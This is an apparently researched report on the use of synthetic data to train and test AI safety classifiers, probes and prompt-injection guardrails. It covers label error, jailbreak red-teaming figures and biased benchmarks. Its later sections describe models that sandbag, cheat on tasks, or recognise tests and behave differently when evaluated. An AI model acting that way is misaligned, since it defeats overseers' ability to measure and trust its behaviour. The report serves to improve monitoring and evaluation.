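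A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that theirs needs about a million times less computation than a separate language model doing the same job. Researchers train a probe on synthetic data by running synthetic text through the model and recording the activations. These are real activations, but the text that produced them may differ from what users write.

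### Measuring label error separately

When a language model writes the examples, developers often label each one according to the instruction, so whatever the model writes when asked for a harmful request is labelled harmful. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, contrast this method with adding labels afterwards, for example with a second model. A model told to write something harmful may refuse or write something harmless on the same topic, which makes the label wrong, but a model that labels finished text also makes mistakes.

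Label errors can look like unrealistic inputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 synthetic prompts labelled "harmful" are actually harmless. A perfect classifier would flag the other 900, so its TRTS recall would be 90% even if every prompt read exactly like a real one. To separate the two problems, an analyst can do the following:

1. Draw a random sample of synthetic texts with each label.
2. Have two people label each text according to the written policy, without seeing the instruction or the original label.
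3. Have a third person settle disagreements, and record how often the first two disagreed.
4. Score the classifier trained on real data twice, once against the original labels and once against the corrected ones.

The part of the TRTS gap that disappears in the last step comes from label error. If about 10% of labels are wrong in a sample of 200 texts per label, the 95% interval on each label's error rate is roughly ±4 points. The analyst can also retrain on corrected labels to see how much TSTR improves, but this takes far more relabelling.

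Label errors can grow when developers push a generator to write difficult examples. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple rewarded a generator when their safety classifier's output didn't match an example's label. The generator soon earned high rewards by writing unsafe text for examples labeled safe, and the reverse, so the classifier was often right and the label wrong. The researchers found the problem by reading the output after the scores failed to improve.

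Ilin and colleagues also cleaned labels automatically, by dropping examples that the classifier still got badly wrong late in training. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, cleaning the training data raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.59, but AUPRC fell slightly, from 0.442 to 0.434. In another step, they discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss, a share they chose by rule of thumb. Filters like these can also remove correctly labelled examples of a rare attack, because a classifier that has seen few such examples may get them badly wrong too. Someone should read a sample of what such a filter removes, or it may delete a whole family of attacks.

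Checking labels with more models helps only if the models make different mistakes. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), Ant Group's set of classifiers for AI agents, takes its benchmark labels from a majority vote of seven language models. If each model mislabelled 10% of texts independently, the majority would be wrong only 0.3% of the time, but this would rise to 10% if all seven mislabelled the same texts. Apartsin and Aperstein similarly warn about critics that share the generator's blind spots.

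The wording of the labelling prompt also affects the labels. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge about 10,000 prompts and documents, with four versions of the instructions. The model's recall on hidden instructions ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. Larger models may vary less, but a developer who labels data with a single prompt can't tell how much the labels depend on its wording.

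McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers checked its labels by labelling about 20 texts from each of six test sets themselves. On average, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time, so GPT-4o's labels seem about as good as one person's. But a probe that always agreed with the researchers would have an accuracy of only about 87% against GPT-4o's labels, while one that copied GPT-4o's mistakes could reach 100%. Part of the probe's test score may therefore come from matching GPT-4o's labels where people would disagree with them.

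### False positives and recall rest on different evidence

Anthropic's classifiers show the difference clearly, because the company could test false positives on its own traffic.

| System | Evidence on false positives | Evidence on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic | In over 3,000 hours, paid testers found no attack that worked on all ten target questions |
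| Improved version, 2025 | Refusals rose by 0.38 points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Refused over 95% of 5,681 constructed attack attempts |
| Successor, 2026 | Flagged 0.05% of production traffic over a month | Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

The 2025 results come from two different systems. The prototype withstood the paid testers but refused nearly half of all traffic. The low refusal rate comes from a later system, which those testers had not targeted. Only its successor has both undergone a long human test and shown a low flag rate.

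The evidence on false positives is good. The 0.38-point rise corresponds to about 19 extra refusals, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. For the successor, Anthropic ran the classifiers silently on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so even without labeling the traffic, we know that false alarms made up at most 0.05% of it.

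False-positive rates vary between sources of benign text. The researchers set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Particular groups of users can also get more false positives than the overall rate suggests. In the 2025 study, the rise in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, which look more like the material the classifiers were meant to block. A developer who expects many chemists among its users should test on chemists' questions.

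The recall figures are harder to interpret. The 5,681 attempts used methods of disguise that were not in the training data, and the researchers kept only attempts that worked on a model without safeguards. That makes them better test cases than the staged denial-of-service attacks, which would never have worked. But all the attempts were aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so for a claim about other questions, the effective n in the 3/n bound is closer to ten than to 5,681.

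Human testing of the successor took an estimated 1,736 hours. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The testers found one in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The improvement is plausible, but this count alone is weak evidence for it, especially since the researchers changed the payments and questions between rounds.

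The result also depends on who is attacking. For an intermediate version of the system, the paid testers found no attack that worked on every question at the required level of detail. Experts outside the program did find attacks that worked on every question, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Recall measured on one group's attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of recall on another's.

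The researchers also kept a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was never in the training data. However, they chose the weights for combining two classifiers on the same collection they used to score the combination. This probably made little difference, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

Real misconduct by AI models is even harder to collect, so researchers often stage it by training or instructing a model to misbehave. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines models that deliberately underperform. Probes trained on a model instructed to underperform failed to catch one of the study's test models.

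### When a test set deserves the name "real"

Papers use "real" and "real-world" loosely. *CourtGuard* (2025), which presents an injection detector, describes its test attacks as real-world, but they came from a contest to attack an email assistant. People wrote the attacks, and many may be cleverer than what criminals send, but the contest set the target and the rules, so the mix of attacks may not match the mix in deployment.

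A workable rule is to call a test set real only if it meets three conditions:

- People or systems produced the inputs in ordinary use, for their own purposes and not for a test.
- Nobody has since rewritten or translated the inputs, or filtered them in a way that removes hard cases.
- The labels come from people or from known outcomes, independently of the model that wrote or labelled the training data.

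The analyst should apply the rule to the benign and harmful cases separately, because they often come from different sources. If people wrote the attacks for a contest or a fee, "staged" is the better word. If a model wrote or substantially rewrote the attacks, the test set is synthetic, even if it comes from another research group.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, come closest to meeting the rule. They built guardrails for two financial applications at JPMorgan and tested the guardrails on real queries that people had labelled. The table applies the rule to their test set and four others.

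| Test set | Source of harmful or high-stakes cases | Labels | Suitable name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Unknown and probably few | None | Real, for false positives only |
| Queries in *Fence* | Real queries to two applications | People | Real |
| Six test sets of McKenzie and colleagues | Five collections written by people, one synthetic | GPT-4o | Mostly human-written, with model labels |
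| Contest attacks in *CourtGuard* | Contest participants | Every entry counts as an attack | Staged |
| Outside benchmarks in *SingGuard-NSFA* | 562 benchmark cases, expanded by machine translation | Seven models | Synthetic or staged |

Staged and synthetic sets are still useful. Paid attackers may find weaknesses that a year of ordinary traffic would not reveal. But a score on such a set is not a full TSTR result, because one of the two distributions is missing.

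### A probe trained on GPT-4o's text

McKenzie and colleagues give the clearest comparison between synthetic and human-written test data. They used GPT-4o to generate pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a short text for each. They varied the language, length and tone, and asked GPT-4o to make the two texts in each pair as similar as possible. They trained probes on about 8,000 of these texts, using activations from one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

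AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts (TSTS) and averaged 0.916 on the six outside test sets. This means that a high-stakes text ranked below a low-stakes one in fewer than 1% of pairs in the synthetic test, but in about 8% of pairs in the outside tests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a more compute-intensive check, not as a system that blocks users by itself.

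The gap between 0.99 and 0.916 has several possible causes. The synthetic texts averaged about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), while two of the outside sets averaged about 800. Some subjects in the outside sets were also missing from the training data. The outside test was easier than deployment in one respect, because the researchers had removed cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or uncertain.

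GPT-4o's first attempts also relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers removed the texts that depended on them most. A classifier based only on word counts still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, using clues such as "crisis" for high stakes and "minor" for low. The finished probe rated a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency".

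The probe had learned more than vocabulary, though. McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-based classifier on the same synthetic data, and it did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets. Any developer can run this check with little effort. If a word-based classifier does nearly as well as the full classifier on real text, the full classifier has probably learned little more than vocabulary from the synthetic data.

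Adding as few as 32 labelled real examples from the outside sources noticeably improved the probe. With 256 real examples, a probe trained first on synthetic text still did better than one trained on the real examples alone. Unlike in most of the mixing tests on network traffic, there was room here for synthetic data to improve the results.

### Holding out whole datasets

Public collections of malicious prompts are often the only available substitute for real attacks. Developers usually combine several collections and split the pooled prompts at random, so the training and test sets both contain prompts from every collection. Fomin measured how much this inflates a classifier's test scores.

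The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. With random splits, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one entire dataset at a time and trained on the rest, its AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. Across the four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

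With a random split, a malicious prompt ranked below 0.4% of harmless ones on average, compared with 8.8% on an unfamiliar dataset. Some of the increase may come from pooling scores from classifiers trained on different data, whose scales may not match. But accuracy within single datasets also fell, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

The results also varied between models in ways that no one could have predicted from the random split. When one dataset of attacks on AI agents was held out, the probe on the Llama model caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

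One explanation for the gap is that the classifiers learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier could name the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises one of these can label its prompts correctly. Dataset recognition can't fully explain the gap, because accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average over five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

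Prompts built from templates inflate measured accuracy even more. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) was 100% accurate on a random split, where the test prompts repeated the wording of the training prompts. When the researchers withheld three attack types from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

For synthetic data, the equivalent of testing on a new dataset is testing on data from a new generation process. *SingGuard-NSFA* used 74 language models to write its training data. All four of its classifiers had an F1 of at least 94% on benchmarks from a similar process, and the largest had 91.3% on cases adapted from outside benchmarks. These scores understate the drop in performance because F1 rises with the share of attacks, which is 46% in the query benchmark from the similar process and 67% in the outside one. If precision and recall were equal on each benchmark,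 an F1 of 94% on the first would mean a false-positive rate of about 5%, and 91.3% on the second would mean about 18%.

The format of the text can matter as much as its source. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 cases from public datasets as longer conversations and as records of AI agents at work. They then further trained a small guardrail model on all the versions. Its F1 rose by 57 points on an outside benchmark of agent records, and by 61 and 18 points on two benchmarks that require the classifier to apply a stated policy. The extra training used only 1,000 cases, so the original model had probably failed largely because the format was new to it.

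Confidence scores also became less reliable. For every public guardrail Pham and colleagues tested, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and how often it was right exceeded 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. A threshold chosen on short synthetic prompts may therefore be useless on agent records, even if the classifier still ranks cases well.

Length causes a similar problem for probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over all the words, a short harmful passage barely changes the average in a long prompt. A 50-word passage makes up half of a 100-word prompt but only 0.5% of a 10,000-word one. One of their new designs uses the highest scores instead of an average, which improved results on long prompts.

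Kramár and colleagues also tested on nine separate sets instead of relying on a single score. They measured false positives on four sets of harmless text, including random long traffic and "hard negatives", which resemble attacks. They measured missed attacks on the other five, including long prompts and conversations with several turns. Four of the nine sets had no counterpart in the training data. Comparing results across the sets can show which change in the data causes a failure. Good results on all nine would not rule out successful attacks by people who adapt to the classifier, because the methods did not significantly reduce those attackers' success.

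### Has the classifier learned harm or the generator's style?

Language models tend to repeat certain phrases, use tidy grammar and produce text of a typical length. If a model writes all the harmful examples and people write all the harmless ones, a classifier can do well in training by detecting the model's style.

For the prompt-injection guardrail in *Fence*, Lakara and colleagues combined 500 harmless queries from real users with 500 unsafe ones from a language model. To make the synthetic queries more realistic, they showed a second model one real and one synthetic query at a time and asked it which was synthetic and why. They used its reasons to rewrite the generator's prompt, then repeated the process.

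Compared with a single pass through the generator, this loop raised macro-F1 on the real test queries from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection, and from 0.45 to 0.66 for a second guardrail that detects off-topic questions. But when the researchers also let the process rewrite the instructions of the model that judged whether queries were synthetic, that model drifted toward judging whether they were harmful, because the two questions had the same answer for every query it was given. A guardrail trained on the same data could instead learn to detect whether a query is synthetic rather than whether it is harmful.

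The results on real queries limit how much the guardrails can have relied on style. The injection guardrail was tested on 467 safe queries and 114 injections, and its published accuracy of 0.95 and macro-F1 of 0.92 are consistent with any recall from about 75% to 100%. It must therefore have learned more than style, but the paper should have reported recall directly because the range is so wide. For the off-topic guardrail, the figures imply that it caught about 22 of 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of 154 acceptable ones. Its accuracy was 0.76, slightly below the 0.77 that accepting every query would achieve. Reliance on style or a vague definition of the topic might explain some of the misses.

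A direct test needs harmful and harmless text from the same generator, and then from a different one:

1. Have generator A, which wrote the training examples, write new pairs of harmful and harmless texts that match in topic, length and format.
2. Give the same instructions to generator B, a model from a different developer.
3. Have people check the labels of all four groups.
4. Run the finished classifier on each group at its normal threshold, and compare the shares that it flags.

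Suppose the results look like this:

| Text written by | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 98% | 45% |
| Generator B | 60% | 6% |

For both generators, the classifier flags harmful texts about 54 percentage points more often than harmless ones, so it has learned something about harm. But it also flags texts from generator A about 39 points more often than matching texts from generator B. An ordinary synthetic test, with harmful text from A and harmless text from real users, would have shown 98% recall and probably very few false alarms, even though recall is only 60% for harmful text without A's style.

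The label check in step 3 matters because generators differ in how often they refuse or soften a request. If a third of B's "harmful" texts were harmless, the classifier would flag fewer of them even if style did not affect its output.

A classifier can pass this test and still depend on stylistic patterns that both generators share. Using several generators from different developers reduces that risk, but all of them may write more neatly than people do. The analyst can also have generator A rewrite some real harmless prompts without changing their meaning. If the classifier flags the rewritten prompts much more often than the originals, it is reacting to the style. This version of the test needs no harmful text, so almost any developer can run it.

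Real attackers also use language models. Some of the paid testers in *Constitutional Classifiers* used them to develop their attacks. Model-written style might be a weak sign of an attack in some settings, but many honest users also write with a model's help, and a classifier that relied on style would flag them too.

The best way to prevent this is to have the same generator write both classes, as in *Constitutional Classifiers* and the study by McKenzie and colleagues. The benign twins in *HaloGuard 1.0* go further by matching vocabulary. If a developer then adds real harmless conversations to reduce false alarms, the imbalance can return, because there are no real harmful conversations to match them. Keeping plenty of generated harmless text in the training set makes style a less reliable clue, and the rewriting test can show whether the classifier still relies on style.

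## Judging a synthetic evaluation set

Synthetic data can also replace a real test set. For example, a vendor might publish 10,000 generated attacks so that customers can compare detectors without handling real attacks. Customers could use the set to estimate a detector's error on real attacks, or only to rank several detectors. Ranking is a lower bar, because the estimated errors can be wrong as long as they put the detectors in the right order.

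A single TRTS score is not enough for either purpose, even if it equals the real baseline. Suppose 10% of real attacks are data theft, which the synthetic set leaves out, and 10% of synthetic attacks have a corrupted field that never occurs in real traffic. Detector A misses every theft and every corrupted record but nothing else, so it misses 10% of the attacks in each set. Detector B misses every corrupted record and 2% of everything else, so it misses 2% of the real attacks and about 12% of the synthetic ones. Detector A's synthetic score equals its real baseline, and A scores higher than B on the synthetic set, even though A misses five times as many real attacks.

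A synthetic set can also be too easy for every classifier, or favour those built with the same generator. To find out, the analyst has to score many classifiers on both synthetic and real data.

### Comparing errors and rankings

The check needs a small set of labelled real cases that neither the generator nor any of the classifiers has used:

1. Collect ten or more classifiers that differ in design and training data, including some with no connection to the generator.
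2. Fix each classifier's threshold.
3. Score every classifier on the synthetic set and on the small real set.
4. For each attack type, and separately for benign cases, subtract the real error from the synthetic error and average the differences over the classifiers.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, again for each type.
6. Resample the real cases to put an interval on both results.

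Kendall's τ is a convenient rank correlation. It counts the pairs of classifiers that the two sets put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Here is a small example with five classifiers:

| Classifier | Error on real attacks | Error on synthetic attacks | Difference |
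|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1% | −3 points |
| B | 6% | 2% | −4 points |
| C | 9% | 3% | −6 points |
| D | 12% | 5% | −7 points |
| E | 19% | 9% | −10 points |
| Average | 10% | 4% | −6 points |

All ten pairs of classifiers are in the same order on synthetic and real data, so τ is 1 and the synthetic set ranks these classifiers correctly. But it understates every error. A buyer who relied on the synthetic figure for A would expect it to miss only a quarter as many attacks as it will.

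The results for one attack type can be quite different from the overall results. If every synthetic theft is blatant, all five classifiers may catch every one. The set then can't rank them on theft, even though the overall τ is still 1.

The real ranking is also uncertain. If A and B disagree on 6% of 300 real attacks, the 95% interval on the difference between their error rates is about ±2.8 points, which is wider than the two-point gap in the table. A synthetic set that put B ahead of A might still be right. It helps to report how often the synthetic and real sets agree on the pairs that the real data can clearly separate.

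### When one generator supplies both training and test data

A TSTS score is biased if the training and test data come from the same generator, because both contain that generator's mistakes. A classifier that learns those mistakes scores higher on the test.

Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) measured the size of this effect in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*. They trained CTGAN up to 20 times on the same real data with different random starting points, and trained a neural network on the output of one run. They tested the network on held-out real data, on more output from the same run, and on output from the other runs. The table gives the average AUROC over 20 repetitions.

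| Dataset | Real test data | Same generator run | Other generator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (artificial) | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles (artificial) | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Adult income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| SEER (prostate cancer) | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

On the circles data, the network was no better than guessing, but it scored an AUROC of 0.82 on the test set from its own generator run. Testing on data from other runs removed nearly all of that error. Across the five datasets, the typical distance from the real score fell from 0.135 to 0.038.

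In the Covid-19 row, however, both synthetic tests gave scores that were too low, and using other runs made the result slightly worse. All the runs had the same design and the same real training data, so they can share errors that comparing them would not reveal.

A test set from the same generator run can also rank classifiers wrongly. On the cancer data, van Breugel and colleagues compared seven kinds of classifier. Logistic regression was the best on real data and XGBoost was fourth, but the test set from the same run exactly reversed the order of the top four. Kendall's τ was only 0.24. The test sets from other runs put all seven in the right order. These rankings use averages over 20 repetitions, and individual scores varied widely, so a ranking from a single synthetic dataset is likely to be less reliable.

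The more flexible classifiers gained most from the shared test set, probably because they can learn more of the generator's mistakes. Making the generator more flexible, by adding layers to CTGAN, also raised the TSTS score but hardly changed the TSTR score, so the larger generator would have seemed to produce better data if judged by TSTS alone.

They recommend that publishers release several synthetic datasets, five for example, each from a separately trained generator and in its own file, so that users can train on some and test on others. For prompts written by a language model, a new random seed changes the data much less than retraining a GAN does, so the separate datasets should come from different models, preferably from different developers.

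### Test sets that favour related systems

A classifier can be related to the test generator even if it never trained on the generator's output. Many guardrails, for instance, are built from a language model that could also write or label the test prompts.

Research on search engines provides some evidence about synthetic evaluation sets. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied 35 search systems from a 2023 competition. People wrote 51 of the 82 test queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older language model, wrote 13. Both people and GPT-4 judged how relevant the retrieved passages were.

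The systems generally scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and higher still with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 rated passages about 0.28 points higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 3. In particular, it labeled fewer passages irrelevant. The systems' rankings changed less than their scores, with moderate to high values of τ.

Systems built on GPT models had a further small advantage when GPT-4 was the judge. They gained an extra 0.03 on one measure of ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their gain on the other measure was too small to distinguish from zero. Rahmani and colleagues had only this collection, so the advantage may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

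A security team can measure the same advantage with the procedure above. Suppose a guardrail built with the test generator has a detection rate 11 percentage points higher on synthetic attacks than on real ones, while the average gap for unrelated guardrails is 5 points. Being built with the test generator then adds about 6 points to the guardrail's synthetic score. It would score higher on the synthetic set than a typical unrelated guardrail whose detection rate on real attacks is 5 points better.

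### Extra test cases for small groups

Synthetic test data can sometimes give a better estimate than the real test data it was generated from. A small real sample has a lot of random error, and a generator can reduce that error by using patterns from similar cases, even though it can't add new facts about the world.

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, tested this on five medical and financial datasets. They fitted CTGAN to the real test set, generated many more records for each small group of people, and measured the classifier's accuracy on those. (Fitting a generator to the test set would spoil a TSTR score, but it is legitimate here because the classifier never trains on the output.) For groups that two characteristics define, such as young women, the estimates were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for the real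 test records alone.

An average error of 12 points is still large. The method also relies on the small group resembling the larger ones, which is more plausible for patients than for attacks. If a test set has six SQL injections and thousands of floods, we can learn little about SQL injection from the floods. The researchers warn that the method may fail when only a handful of real cases exist.

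One way to show an estimate's uncertainty is to train several generators and take the average score plus or minus two standard deviations. In tests with five or ten generators, these intervals contained the true accuracy more often than the usual bootstrap intervals did, and they were narrower. But they measure only how much the generators differ, so a mistake common to all the generators would not widen the interval.

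The same approach can estimate performance in a new place. Van Breugel and colleagues used it to predict how classifiers trained on cancer patients in the United States would perform on British patients. They took the British distribution of some characteristics, such as age, and had the generator fill in the rest of each record. The estimates were off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.26 when they used the American test set. The method assumes that the other columns depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries. An analyst who knows the mix of protocols on a new network could try the same thing, but it would not help with attacks that look different there.

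### Correcting the estimate with a few real labels

The simplest correction is to add the difference between the real and synthetic error rates to the synthetic rate, which only reproduces the real rate. Suppose a detector's error is 4% on the synthetic set and 10% on 200 labelled real cases. Adding the six-point difference to 4% gives 10%, which the analyst already knew from the real cases. The synthetic data can help only if something links it to the real data.

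Other classifiers can provide the link. In the example with five classifiers, a straight line fits the results well:

real error ≈ 2.6 + 1.85 × synthetic error (both in percent).

The line is within one percentage point of the real error for all five classifiers. It predicts a real error of 10% for a sixth classifier with a synthetic error of 4%, and 2.6% for one with no synthetic errors. The prediction is reasonable only if the new classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes as the others. To check, the analyst can leave out each classifier in turn, refit the line and see how well it predicts the real error of the one left out.

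A second option is to keep the inputs real and make only the labels synthetic. A language model labels a large number of real cases, and people label a small random sample of them. The corrected estimate is:

error by model labels on all cases + (error by human labels − error by model labels) on the sample.

Suppose a detector's error on 10,000 real prompts is 4.0% according to the model's labels. In a sample of 200, the detector makes 16 errors (8.0%) according to human labels and nine (4.5%) according to the model's. The corrected error is 4.0 + (8.0 − 4.5) = 7.5%. If the two sets of labels differ on nine of the 200 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±2.9 points, compared with ±3.8 for the human labels alone. Without the model's labels, people would have to label about 130 more prompts to get the same precision. The gain in precision is larger when the model rarely disagrees with people,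 but the correction removes the model's bias on average either way. The method requires real inputs, and a random sample of ordinary traffic will contain very few attacks.

A third method uses the real labels to choose which synthetic cases to count. In November 2025, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable*, derived a lower bound on a classifier's true error. Leaving out terms that become small with enough data, it is

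true error ≥ synthetic error − ε.

To compute ε, the analyst assigns each synthetic case to the nearest labelled real case and averages the difference in the classifier's loss between the two. The OSYN method generates a very large number of synthetic cases and keeps those that maximize the right-hand side.

When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a synthetic case adds 1 to the total if the classifier gets both that case and its real neighbour wrong, subtracts 1 if it gets only the real neighbour wrong, and adds nothing if it gets the real neighbour right. The bound therefore can't exceed the share of synthetic cases whose real neighbour the classifier gets wrong. In effect, OSYN reweights the real errors, using the generator to estimate how common each kind of case is.

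Hoang Thanh and colleagues tested OSYN on credit, bank-marketing and income data with eight classifiers each. They had 500 labelled real cases per dataset and deliberately overrepresented the rarer class. On the bank data, the plain synthetic error was 8 to 15 points above the true error of about 10%, so synthetic tests aren't always too easy. OSYN's bound was below the true error in all 24 cases, by at most 4.5 points. The bound also got looser as the generator got worse, with the gap in a simulation growing from 1.5 points with a perfect generator to 3.7 with the worst one they tried.

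These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers fitted the generator to the same large dataset from which they calculated the true error, and someone with only 500 labels wouldn't have that data. They also didn't compare OSYN with reweighting the 500 cases to the correct class ratio, which might have fixed much of the bias. A lower bound is also less useful for security than an upper bound. It shows that a detector misses at least a certain share of attacks, but the operator needs to know the largest share it could miss.

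### Sets built to be harder than reality

Designers make some synthetic test sets hard on purpose to find a classifier's weaknesses, so a low TRTS score may mean that the set is working as intended. The score doesn't estimate how often the classifier will fail in use, because nobody knows how often such hard cases occur in practice.

*NodeSyn*, a method from researchers at Google (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), is a good example. It uses a language model to divide a subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics, then search for published sources on each topic and note which groups of people they concern. The model then writes prompts from the point of view of those people. The researchers gave the prompts to four chat models and used another language model to judge the answers. The table shows how often the chat models answered prompts about self-harm unsafely.

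| Chat model | Human-written prompts | Generic synthetic prompts | NodeSyn prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

All four models had higher failure rates on the NodeSyn prompts than on the human-written ones, but their overall ranking stayed the same. The ranking did change on medical advice, where Model C had the lowest failure rate on human-written prompts (17.5%) and the second highest on NodeSyn prompts (31.3%).

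Rashid and colleagues also gave the self-harm prompts to three guard models (safety classifiers). The next table shows the share of prompts each model labelled safe.

| Guard model | Human-written prompts | NodeSyn prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29.6% | 73.0% |
| B | 13.7% | 56.4% |
| C | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Guard model C flagged the fewest human-written prompts but the most NodeSyn prompts. A buyer would therefore pick C based on the hard NodeSyn set but B based on the human-written set. Neither set shows which guard is better in use, because that depends on the mix of ordinary and hard harmful prompts. If B misses 14% of ordinary harmful prompts and 56% of hard ones, its overall miss rate is about 14% when 1% of harmful prompts are hard and 35% when half are.

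The researchers call the high figures a critical deficiency in the guard models, but some of the "safe" labels may be correct. Many NodeSyn prompts are indirect questions from people such as researchers and healthcare professionals. Reviewers checked that the prompts were about self-harm, which is different from checking that a guard model should block them.

The judge's mistakes can also distort failure rates. Reviewers checked a sample of 700 judgments and found that 8.6% were wrong, more than four times model C's failure rate on human-written self-harm prompts. Without knowing how many of the mistakes were false alarms, we can't tell how much of such a low rate reflects real failures.

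Failure rate is a poor measure of a hard evaluation set, because wrong labels and confusing prompts also raise it. A better measure is the number of different weaknesses that the set reveals and people confirm. NodeSyn records the topic and user group behind each prompt, which makes them easier to count. For example, questions about emergency medical protocols and malpractice liability produced many of the failures on medical advice. Developers can fix such a weakness and then write new prompts on the same topic to test the fix.

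### Systems that recognise a test

In a test of an AI model's behaviour, even realistic prompts may produce unrepresentative behaviour, because the model may detect the test and act differently. This is a fidelity problem for any monitor trained or evaluated on recordings of the test.

Such recognition is common, and models often don't mention it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that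 this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

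*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use and found that all six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description moved the score in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may explain the cheating result, since the added line mentioned the measurement of behaviour as well as the benchmark.

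The size and direction of the effect vary between models, so no single correction will turn test behaviour into an estimate of behaviour in use. Hsu and Arnesen instead measure the gap for each model by matching test situations with comparable decisions from real use. A developer with real transcripts can do the same for a monitor by comparing its recall on staged misconduct with its recall on any confirmed misconduct in real use.
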